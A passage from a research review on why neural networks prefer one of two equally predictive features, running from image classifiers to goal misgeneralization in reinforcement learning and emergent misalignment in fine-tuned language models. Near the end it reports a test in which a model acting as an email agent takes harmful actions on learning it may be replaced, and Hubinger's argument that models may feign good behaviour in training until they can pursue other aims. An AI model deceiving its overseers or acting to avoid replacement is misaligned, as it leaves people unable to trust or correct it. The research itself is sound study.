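$$\frac{P(\text{colour}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{shape}\mid\text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{colour})}{P(\text{shape})}.$$

More images of the same kinds would not change this ratio. If the bound were tight with $a = 1$, and the shape rule took ten more bits to describe than the colour rule, training would find the colour rule about 1,000 times as often.

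### What separates speed from abundance

Both explanations predict that the simpler or stronger feature usually wins, so seeing it win in experiments with equally predictive features doesn't favour either one. Scimeca and colleagues' basin measurements don't either, because a large basin for colour could mean that there are many colour solutions or that the gradient leads towards colour from most points in parameter space.

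| | If speed decides | If abundance decides |
|---|---|---|
| Order of learning | The winning feature appears first, and the other may follow later | No prediction |
| Starting weights that already use the harder feature | The harder feature can survive training | The start makes little difference |
| Random sampling instead of gradient descent | The preferred feature may change or the preference weaken | The preference stays the same |

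The evidence favors speed over abundance as the explanation for the order of learning. The Waterbirds outputs show that the background's influence settles first, and LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that the shortcut is learned first in their setting. Abundance is consistent with these results but can't explain them. The starting weights also matter, at least when they are far enough from random, as in Shah and colleagues' runs that began with a network that already used slabs.

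In 2022 Chiang and colleagues proposed the *volume hypothesis*, which *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) describes as the idea that good solutions take up more of the weight space than bad ones. The most direct test is random sampling. The simplest version, guess-and-check, draws weights at random until a network fits the training data. Chiang and colleagues found that guess-and-check generalized about as well as gradient descent on very simple tasks.

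*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) compared networks trained by gradient descent with networks found by guess-and-check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data. Both kinds fitted a small training set perfectly. Wider networks generalized better only if gradient descent had trained them, so the benefit of width came from the training method. Deeper networks generalized worse under both methods, which suggests the architecture was responsible. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) proved that in matrix factorization, a simplified model, guess-and-check generalizes worse as width increases and can do worse than gradient descent. But guess-and-check improved with depth in that model, so the effect of depth seems to depend on the model and the task.

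Yang and colleagues, in contrast, reported in 2026 that in many of their tests, typical solutions generalized at least as well as those found by gradient descent. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the studies had used very different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, because guess-and-check takes far too long with more, while Yang and colleagues used many. Pakman and colleagues therefore tested training sets of intermediate size.

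The networks had weights that could only be $+1$ or $-1$. Even the smallest network had about 76,000 weights, too many to check every possible setting. The method instead takes a random walk through the weight settings and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The amount of steering needed shows how many settings have each combination. Some runs took more than three weeks. For the base network, the table compares the most common test accuracy among settings that fit the training data perfectly with the test accuracy that gradient descent reached.

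| Images and training examples | Random fit | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Digits, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Digits, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Random fits did far better than the 10 per cent expected by chance, so abundance explains a good part of the networks' success. But gradient descent did better than random fits, by a wide margin when data were scarce. The gap generally shrank with more data, although in the deeper network it grew slightly between 300 and 600 digits. These networks are small and have unusual weights, so the pattern may not extend to ordinary ones.

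It is also unclear which row of the table an exact tie resembles. More data help random fits because each new example rules out some of the bad solutions, but no new example rules out either of two exactly tied rules. When it comes to which of the two is learned, an exact tie may therefore stay closer to the small-data case, where the training method mattered most.

Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume is a fundamental explanation. Whether a solution generalizes well depends on the test data, so the claim that good solutions take up more space is partly about that data. They regard the larger volume as a consequence of simplicity bias, which is a property of the network and its random weights. Simplicity bias is the more useful explanation when two features are equally predictive, since it doesn't require deciding which feature is better.

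The two explanations can also work together. Training starts from random weights, which usually give a simple function, and the gradient then strengthens whatever feature reduces the loss fastest. But the sampling studies measured accuracy on ordinary test images, not which of two tied features a network used. A more direct test would draw random weights until they fit data in which two features are exactly tied, then compare the resulting networks with trained networks of the same design on a conflict test. Random drawing is practical here because an exact tie needs few distinct examples. In the linear example, random fits follow the stronger feature about 80 per cent of the time and gradient descent from zero follows it every time, so a few hundred random fits would be enough to tell the two apart.

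## What changes which feature wins

If the winning feature depends partly on how training works, changing the training set-up should sometimes change which feature wins on the same data. Early attempts to change the winner mostly failed. Shah and colleagues varied the optimizer, activation function and size of the starting weights, but their networks still relied on the linear coordinate. Later experiments have changed the winner, or at least reduced its lead. Marty and colleagues found that the amount of training data also matters. Even the random seed can change which feature a reinforcement learning agent relies on.

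### A handwritten digit against a single pixel

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared stochastic gradient descent with Muon, the optimizer that Yunis had tried on stacked images. Muon treats the gradient for each layer as a matrix $G$ and splits it into perpendicular patterns, each with its own strength. In symbols, $G = USV^\top$, where the diagonal matrix $S$ holds the strengths. Gradient descent uses $G$ as it is, so strong patterns get large updates and weak patterns get small ones. Muon leaves out $S$:

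$$W_{k+1} = W_k - h\,UV^\top.$$

Every pattern then gets an update of the same size. In practice Muon only approximates this, and it also adds momentum.

In a network with two linear layers, dropping $S$ changes the order of learning. Gradient descent learns the patterns in the data one at a time, strongest first, and a pattern of strength $s$ takes a time proportional to $1/s$. A simplified version of Muon learns all the patterns at the same rate, so each takes a time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$, and the weakest are finished first.

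In the earlier linear example with features of strength 3 and 1, gradient descent made the stronger feature's contribution about 2,000 times as large as the weaker one's when each feature passed through two weights in a row. If each update instead uses only the sign of the gradient, all four weights grow equally and the ratio is only 3 to 1. The stronger feature still wins a conflict test, but by much less. Dragutinović and colleagues note that in a network of this kind, sign updates are mathematically the same as simplified Muon.

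The main experiment used MNIST digits with one extra bright pixel whose position depended on the class, so the digit and the pixel were equally predictive. In the conflict test, each digit appeared with another class's pixel. A small convolutional network trained with stochastic gradient descent classified more of these images by the digit, while the same network trained with Muon classified more of them by the pixel. The preference under stochastic gradient descent had levelled off after 100 passes through the data, so it was probably not temporary. A decoder could read both features from the last hidden layer of either network, so the optimizer had changed which feature the network relied on without removing the other from that layer.

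The pixel rule is simpler by most measures, since a linear classifier can follow it perfectly. Stochastic gradient descent favoured the digit anyway, probably because a digit covers many pixels and is therefore the stronger signal. On images that contained only the digit, stochastic gradient descent reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon when the extra pixel in training was dim, but a lower one when it was bright. The experimenters found a similar crossover on conflict images when only 95 or 90 per cent of the training images had the pixel. These figures are the highest accuracies reached at any point in training, though, and a designer without such test images wouldn't know when to stop training.

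Equal learning rates explain why the network trained with Muon started to use the pixel earlier, but not why it ended up relying on the pixel more than on the handwriting. One possible reason is that the pixel is identical in every image of a class, whereas handwriting varies. This might also explain why Muon did not help Yunis's network use the photographs, since pictures of trucks share no such fixed pattern.

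The choice of optimizer can also settle a tie between two rules. In another experiment, seven input sources each had their own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network had to translate these numbers into vectors at seven outputs. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and output. A network could fit these by memorizing each combination or by learning one translation that they all share. Gradient descent and simplified Muon both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the network trained by gradient descent was right on the other 35 combinations. When many combinations use the same weights, their gradients add up, so gradient descent learns the shared rule faster. Simplified Muon removes this advantage. In a related experiment with Transformers, gradient descent also lost its advantage after a change of loss function or the addition of layer normalization, a standard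 way of rescaling activity inside the network.

### Noise from small batches

Li and colleagues argue that the noise from small batches in stochastic gradient descent works against shortcuts. They model training with evolutionary game theory, in which players in a population switch to strategies that earn higher payoffs. The players are the training examples. Each one pushes the weights in a direction that strengthens either the core feature or the shortcut, and its payoff is how much its own loss falls after the update.

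Let $x$ be the share of examples that push towards the core feature. When each update uses the whole training set, the average payoffs are

$$p_{\text{core}} = a_c\big[x - \gamma(1-x)\big], \qquad p_{\text{short}} = a_s\big[\gamma x + (1-x)\big].$$

The factors $a_c$ and $a_s$ depend on how much of each feature the network has already learned, and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Because of the minus sign, a core example loses when other examples push towards the shortcut, while a shortcut example gains regardless of the others.

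Suppose a network has learned a little of the shortcut and nothing of the core feature, with $\gamma = 0.5$, $a_c = 1.1$ and $a_s = 0.8$. Each example earns 1.1 if all of them push towards the core feature, and 0.8 if all of them push towards the shortcut. But with an even split, core examples earn only about 0.28 and shortcut examples earn 0.6, so the shortcut spreads. The core feature gains ground only if it starts with about two thirds of the examples.

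Li and colleagues also let examples occasionally switch strategy at random, and proved where the population ends up as these switches become rare. Every example ends up pushing towards the shortcut with full-batch updates, but towards the core feature with small random batches and enough examples. Small batches allow this because a few core examples sometimes fall into the same one. In the illustration, they would then earn 1.1 each, more than the shortcut examples elsewhere, and their strategy could spread.

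The theorems rest on strong assumptions. The network must already contain two subnetworks that share no neurons, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Each example has exactly two strategies, which are perpendicular and equally large, and their angles to the weight updates stay fixed. The small-batch theorem also assumes that $a_c$ is greater than $a_s$. That is easier to justify when the shortcut sometimes fails, because the network then has to memorize the exceptions. An exact tie has no exceptions, so the theorem gives little reason to expect small batches to favour the core feature. For near-exact ties, LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof is evidence against that expectation, since their network follows the shortcut even though it trains on a fresh sample at each step.

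Li and colleagues trained networks on images of coloured digits in which the colour matched the label 90 per cent of the time. Colour accounted for 25.4 per cent of the variation in the pixels and the digit category for 16.6 per cent, which gave colour an early advantage. Full-batch training and training with batches of 128 both fitted the training data completely. On new images from the same source, full-batch training reached 97.10 per cent accuracy and batches of 128 reached 98.06 per cent. A network that used only colour would score about 90 per cent, so both networks used the digits, and the difference between them is small. A more direct measurement showed that smaller batches reduced reliance on colour and random noise in the images increased it.

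To check the assumption about subnetworks, they retrained the last layer separately for colour and for digits, with a penalty that kept most of the weights at zero. Of the 32 neurons feeding that layer, three carried the digit category and a different one carried the colour. This shows that the two features use separate neurons near the output of a trained network, but the theorems require them to be separate throughout the network and from early in training.

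### Learned activation functions

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input. They built it from about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines, so it could take almost any shape, and tuned it in two loops. The inner loop trained a new network with the function fixed. The outer loop then adjusted the function so that networks trained with it would do better on validation data.

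In one test, each image combined a digit with a photograph, and both parts predicted which of ten classes the image belonged to. A network with ReLU activations relied only on the digits, and its accuracy was at chance, 10 per cent, when the digits were random. The experimenters then tuned one activation function on validation images in which only the photograph was informative, and another on images in which only the digit was. Each function made the network rely more on the part it was tuned for, although the training images and the optimizer were the same.

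Teney and colleagues conclude that simplicity bias comes from the match between architecture and data and is not an inevitable effect of stochastic gradient descent. The experiment does show that an architecture can favour photographs. But the experimenters tuned the activation function using validation images in which the two features were no longer equally predictive, so they built in their own preference for photographs. Even with this function, accuracy on photographs stayed below that of a network trained on images where only the photograph was informative. After enough training the network again relied mainly on digits, so the new function seems only to have delayed that result.

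Outside ties, the benefits depended on the task. To measure complexity, Teney and colleagues followed a network's output along the straight line between two training examples and added up all its rises and falls:

$$\text{TV}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x_1,x_2}\int_{x_1}^{x_2} |f'(x)|\,dx.$$

On 16 tabular datasets, such as credit records, ordinary networks usually did worse than decision trees, but learned activations closed the gap. In modular arithmetic, where the best function repeats, networks with learned activations learned an addition task about ten times faster. These improvements came with more complex functions. In image classification, learned activations barely helped, and a search that started from ReLU ended close to GeLU, a smooth version of ReLU already in wide use. On the same images, learned activations helped considerably when the network had to output the digit's value as a number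 instead of choosing a class.

Teney and colleagues also randomly changed the weights of trained networks. For one tabular dataset, the functions they found near the best solution were much more complex than those near a ReLU solution. This fits the abundance explanation, because changing the activation function changes which functions are common among the possible weight settings. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* finds a stronger simplicity bias in Vision Transformers than in ResNets. In the image-and-text models it tested, the best strength of the bias varied by task.

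### Blocking what the network learned first

Yunis tried to make a network use the harder feature without telling it which feature that was. The method trains a four-layer network on stacked digits and photographs and then finds the three strongest input directions in each weight matrix. It restarts training from new weights but blocks those directions. If the columns of $V$ are the blocked directions, each gradient becomes

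$$\nabla W' = \nabla W\,(I - VV^\top),$$

which removes any part of the update that lies along them. After each round, the method adds three more directions to the list.

In the early rounds, the network relied on the digits, as it does in ordinary training. In later rounds, it misclassified more than 70 per cent of images when the photograph was swapped for one from the other class, so it now relied on the photographs. Training error stayed close to zero in every round, but error on new images rose because the photographs are harder to classify.

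Pictures of the first-layer weights show how the change came about. In the first round, the two strongest directions were detectors for the digits 0 and 1. In later rounds, the network used increasingly fine details of the digits' curves. It turned to the photographs only after the method had blocked most of the useful information in the digits. This resembles the experiment in which Shah and colleagues removed the easier linear coordinate and networks learned the slabs. The result confirms that the network can learn from photographs, but the method doesn't make it favor them while clear digits are still available.

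The method did not scale to larger networks. Yunis trained groups of networks on ImageNet and tested how well a linear classifier could use their combined features on CIFAR-100, a different image dataset. Groups trained with blocked directions reached 30.4 per cent accuracy, against 29.8 for groups that differed only in their random starting weights. A large network can apparently relearn the same feature along a new direction. Penalizing similar internal activity raised accuracy to 35.7 per cent, but it did not improve language modelling.

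### Pretraining and earlier training

A pretrained network begins with weights that already respond to many features, so a feature that is hard for an untrained network to learn may be easy for a pretrained one. Lim and colleagues tested this with photographs of dogs and cats in which 95 per cent of the cats were dark and 95 per cent of the dogs were light. They estimated each feature's availability by using the neural tangent kernel to measure how closely the feature matched the directions the network learns fastest. For an untrained ResNet-18, colour was more available than species, and the network came to rely on colour. For a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, species was more available, and the network relied on that instead. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, so this is an especially favourable case for pretraining.

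*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports a similar benefit from training the earlier layers on data without the shortcut. The final layers then had to use core features, but these networks made more errors on datasets where the shortcut was always present.

Earlier training gives much less protection if two features are exactly tied in later training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, laid artificial textures over CIFAR-10 photographs. The texture matched the object's class in 10 per cent (chance with ten classes) to 100 per cent of images in the first stage of training, and in all images in the second. The table shows how often the networks followed the texture when it conflicted with the object, averaged over a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18.

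| Texture matches object in first stage | Before second stage | After 1 pass | After 48 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8% | 82.7% | 100% |
| 50% | 55.8% | 98.1% | 100% |
| 75% | 74.7% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Networks that had almost never followed the texture did so in most cases after a single pass through the new data. This need not contradict Shah and colleagues' finding that a network trained on slabs kept using them after a linear coordinate appeared, because Park and colleagues' networks had not learned the objects well. Even after the most favourable first stage, they recognized only 30.5 per cent of the objects in conflict images. Learning the texture could therefore still correct a lot of error, whereas gradient starvation would hold back a new feature in a network that already fits its training data.

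Park and colleagues also froze several networks, most of them pretrained, and trained only a linear classifier on their features. When the texture matched the object in 75 per cent of the training images, the classifier followed the texture in 29.3 per cent of images where the two conflicted. When they matched in every training image, this rose to 85.5 per cent. The frozen features still contained information about the object, but the classifier gave more weight to the texture. Pretraining can make a core feature easier to use, but later data may still contain a shortcut that is easier to use.

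### Do the reversals refute a general simplicity bias?

If a different optimizer or a few weeks of pretraining can change which feature wins, networks may seem to have no general preference for simple features. The preference would then come from the standard training set-up, and researchers would have mistaken it for a general property of learning.

A possible reply is that every set-up has its own ordering of features from easy to hard, and training favours whichever tied feature is easier. Pretraining on ImageNet moves the kind of animal ahead of coat colour in that ordering, and the network then relies on the kind of animal. Yunis's results also suggest an ordering, since the blocked network moved from whole digits to fine details and only then to photographs. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, each digit appeared with only two of four kinds of photograph. The trained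 network first used the digit to narrow the answer to two classes, then the photograph to choose between them. When a photograph of a dog appeared with a digit that had accompanied only cars and cats, the network classified it as a cat 99 per cent of the time.

Accepting this reply means giving up the idea that one fixed measure of simplicity, such as the number of linear pieces, predicts which feature wins in every network. The digit's win over the single pixel already counts against that idea, and it happened under ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The reply is also circular if the only evidence for an ordering of features is which one won.

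Lim and colleagues come closest to avoiding this problem, because they estimated availability separately from reliance. The reply could be tested for the digit and the pixel by training networks on each feature alone, once with each optimizer, and recording how many examples and steps they need. If the digit is easier to learn under stochastic gradient descent and the pixel is easier under Muon, the reply explains the reversal. If the digit is easier under both, the pixel's win under Muon needs another explanation.

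Muon is a particularly useful test because, in the simplified theory, it learns all patterns at the same rate. If real networks behaved that way, Muon might favour no pattern, and the winner of a tie might depend on the random starting weights, as it did among Shah and colleagues' 5-slabs. Repeating the experiment from many starting points would show whether the pixel wins consistently. To test learned activation functions, experimenters could use guess-and-check on the tied data. If the resulting networks also favour photographs, the new function has made photograph rules more abundant; otherwise, its effect depends on how gradient descent learns.

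The effect of how much the features differ in difficulty also needs testing. Muon changed which feature won when a digit competed with a pixel, but not when a digit competed with a photograph, and Shah and colleagues' linear coordinate beat the slabs under every optimizer they tried. Perhaps the set-up changes the winner only when the two features are close in difficulty. Experimenters could test many pairs of equally predictive features in many set-ups, varying the difference in difficulty within each pair. A general simplicity bias predicts that when the difference is large, the same feature of a pair wins in nearly every set-up. If the winner still depends on the set-up when the difference is large, but measurements of each feature on its own predict the winner, then only the relative claim is true. If those measurements don't predict the winner either, ease of learning doesn't explain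 how networks settle ties.

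## When the tied features are goals: reinforcement learning and language models

Researchers often describe what a trained system has learned as a goal when the system acts, such as by moving through a maze or advising a user, but not when it only sorts images by colour. Goals can be ambiguous in the same way as the coloured shapes, because two goals may require the same behaviour in every training situation but different behaviour elsewhere.

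### Two goals that earn the same reward

In reinforcement learning, a network called the agent observes a situation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent's rule for picking actions is its *policy*, and the designers' rule for giving rewards is the *reward function*. Suppose a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, and the cheese is in the same corner of every training maze. A mouse that heads for the cheese and a mouse that heads for the corner take the same steps and earn the same reward, so the cheese's appearance and its position are equally predictive of where the reward is.

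Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, defined such cases formally. Let $R$ be the intended reward function, $\tilde{R}$ a proxy such as "reach the corner", and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in maze $\theta$. The maze does not distinguish the two goals if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal:

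$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

If no training maze distinguishes the goals, training gives no signal against pursuing the proxy. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the mazes do distinguish them, and total reward runs from 0 to 1, a policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most $\alpha$ on average, because it is perfect in all the other mazes. Training rarely finds the best policy. If it can stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, it can stop at the proxy-pursuing one whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. If the cheese is out of its corner in one maze in a thousand, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not that it is likely, because it leaves out inductive bias.

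Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose repeatedly choosing the training mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. A mouse that ignores the cheese then keeps meeting mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. They proved that a policy close to optimal by this worst-case standard also does well after deployment. In their grid-world experiments, training methods based on this standard were more robust than training on a fixed mix of mazes, but they sometimes failed too. The method breaks a tie between goals by finding mazes that distinguish them, so it needs such mazes to be available for training, with a correct reward in them.

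### Why researchers say that the agent wants something

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of what happens when goals that were tied in training call for different behavior. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent stays competent in a new environment but earns little reward, because it appears to be optimizing a different reward function from the intended one. The paper calls this other function the agent's *behavioral objective*.

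The mouse's competence makes it natural to describe it as wanting something. A classifier that misclassifies a blue triangle makes one wrong choice, but a mouse that runs to the wrong corner makes dozens of choices, avoids dead ends in a maze it has never seen, and reaches the same corner it would reach in any other maze. Saying that it wants to reach the corner predicts all of this in a few words.

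Langosco and colleagues turned this into a test that compares how probable a recorded path is if it comes from an agent pursuing some goal with how probable it is if it comes from an arbitrary policy without one. In a small grid world, a path that led efficiently to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, while a path that got stuck when the starting point moved had a probability of about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it depends on prior assumptions about which goals are likely. It also uses only behaviour, so a high score doesn't show that the network represents a goal internally.

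### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end during training. When they later put it in random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

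An agent running right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so the number of coins it collects has to be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. Even that small advantage may come from better survival, since the agent ran past coins it could have taken.

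The agent might have learned to head for the wall at the end rather than to run to the right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. But the training method also gives the agent a second output, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. That estimate was highest just before the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on it. The two outputs had therefore learned different proxies, so there is no single answer to what goal the agent learned.

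Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels broke the exact tie and made the failure much rarer. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In Langosco and colleagues' cheese maze, however, the mouse kept using position when the cheese could be anywhere in a small region around the corner, and stopped only when the region was quite large.

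The goals don't need to be exactly tied. In another game, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key, although half were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys may have been easier to learn because keys turn up more often than rewards.

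### Colour, shape and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues used one maze task to test whether an agent would follow colour or shape. In training, the agent had to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it could not rely on location. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent took the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, and the researchers report that their results are consistent across random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. This looks like the preference for colour that Scimeca and colleagues found in image classifiers.

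Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why this happened. They noticed that the agent sees a shrunken image of the maze, in which the lines disappeared about half the time but the gems only about 20 per cent of the time. The gems were therefore easier to see, whatever their colour. They redrew the objects in pure colours, used small mazes without dead ends, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set both the starting weights and the training mazes. They then tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes.

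Most of the agents still went to the yellow gem rather than the red line, though several had no preference. But when a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line, and others still preferred the gem. The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose starts from how images reach the network, as three separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue light. Yellow is red and green together. On a black background, the objects appear in these grids as follows:

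| Object | Red grid | Green grid | Blue grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |

An agent can find the yellow line in training by looking at the red grid, the green grid or both. If it uses only the green grid, it can't see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem when offered the two. If it uses only the red grid, it can't see a green line. When the experimenters had agents choose between a red line and a green line on black backgrounds, the agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between those two lines also predicted much of its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, with an $R^2$ of 0.56.

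The table doesn't show why an agent that uses the green grid would choose a green line over a yellow gem, since both appear in that grid. Perhaps the agent chooses by shape when the grid doesn't decide between them. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had also learned something about shape. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

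The claim that such agents prefer colour to shape holds only in a weak form, in that most agents choose the gem when tested on the original pair of objects. "Colour" was the experimenters' category. The agents were using brightness in one or more grids, and which grid an agent relied on was largely arbitrary. Red and green are about equally easy to read from the pixels, so this resembles Shah and colleagues' experiment with coordinates of equal complexity, in which the starting weights determined which coordinate the model used. When the test object was changed, the arbitrary difference between agents made it look as if some preferred colour and others shape.

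A training procedure can therefore produce a preference in most runs, while any particular agent may lack it. Experimenters who train only a few agents would probably miss a behaviour that occurs once in 500 runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that nobody could afford to repeat their experiment with the largest models, which developers train once. They also concede that their mazes may be too simple to teach an agent much about shape.

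### Narrow and general solutions in language models

A language model learns to predict text, and developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure computer code could make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from other narrow datasets, with 99 per cent of the resulting models' answers coherent, compared with 67 per cent in earlier work. The effect appeared in models with only half a billion parameters. A single rank-1 adapter, an added set of weights that changes one layer along one direction, could also produce it.

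Suppose the fine-tuning data contain only medical questions with bad advice. A model can fit them by giving bad advice only on medical questions, or on everything. The two rules agree on every training example, and it isn't obvious which is simpler. The general rule is shorter to state because it has no condition about medicine, but the narrow rule changes less of the model's existing behaviour. Experts surveyed before the original result came out found it highly unexpected.

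Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the two solutions in "Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard" (2026). According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo's team used measures of efficiency and stability to show that the general solution is much easier to reach. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the model lowers the loss a lot, and stable if the loss stays low when that change is disturbed. Efficiency is close to the idea that the faster-learned feature wins. Stability fits the abundance explanation better, since a solution that survives disturbance has many others near it that also work.

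Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a less harmful solution by changing only how training proceeds. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using learning rates that fell steadily, restarted, or rose and fell in cycles. They then looked for runs that fitted the data at least as well as another run but behaved better on other subjects. The largest difference in behavior shrank as they added test answers, as it would if it were mostly noise. In most of their experiments, lower training loss went with more misalignment. However, the search covered only one dataset and a few schedules, and all the runs may have reached the same solution.

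Another of their results doesn't fit the idea of two competing rules. They fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Both sets made the models more broadly misaligned, though the downvoted answers had a larger effect. Good chemistry answers contain no harmful rule to generalize, so some of the damage may come from forgetting, because further training of any kind can overwrite a model's earlier safety training.

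Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, question how widely the general solution applies. Before fine-tuning, they recorded a model's internal activity on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts, and measured how far each test prompt lay from the centre of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts farther from that centre tended to get less harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. These figures are for groups of up to 20 prompts and for the layer where the correlation was strongest, so distance would be a weaker guide to any single answer. Still, a model that had learned to be harmful everywhere should not show this pattern.

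When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote training examples in another format without changing their content, for instance by turning medical advice into computer code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5 per cent on average. They also tested whether all these models share one internal direction for misalignment. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical direction was almost unrelated to the one from insecure code (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the medical model lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised the rate to 15.28 per cent.

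They argue from this that fine-tuning doesn't give a model an evil character. Models that were instructed to be evil, without fine-tuning, showed an average correlation with distance of −0.08. But the correlation varied widely between models, with +0.69 in one and −0.66 in another. In the second model, fine-tuning produced almost the same correlation as the instruction. The evidence is stronger against a single shared direction than against an adopted character.

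Surface features can also mislead the experimenters. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely due to a difference in response length. When the lengths were equalized and the content kept the same, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. So "narrow" and "general" are probably too few categories. The fine-tuning data don't determine how far a behaviour should spread or along which features, and those features could include format and length.

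### The same cheese preferences, two different values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, fine-tuned two copies of a language model on identical, deliberately ambiguous conversations in which the assistant states preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. A preference for affordable things would explain these choices, and so would a preference for American things. The copies differed in one earlier stage of training, in which one was trained on documents that explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other on documents that explained them by American values.

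After the same fine-tuning, the first model favoured cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly. The documents therefore determined which values each model adopted, and the ambiguous cheese conversations strengthened them.

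Neither value became simpler to state between the two runs. The value the model generalized to depended on what it had learned before, much as pretraining on ImageNet changed whether Lim and colleagues' network used the species or the coat colour of dogs and cats. Li, Wichers and colleagues used the same method to reduce harmful behaviour in a test where a model, acting as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another.

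### Can simplicity predict a model's goals?

A tie between goals is most worrying if no training situation could break it. A capable model might behave well in training only because good behaviour keeps it in use until it can pursue some other aim. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argued that this is the default outcome of machine learning. A deceptive model and an honest one behave the same way in training, so which one training produces depends on inductive biases. Hubinger compared the case to coloured shapes, where a network "always learns to generalize based on color", though the maze agents show that this does not always happen.

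Hubinger considered two accounts of these biases, one in which the path of training affects the solution and one in which nearly all paths lead to the same simplest solution. These roughly match the explanations by speed and by abundance, respectively, and Hubinger leaned slightly towards the second account.

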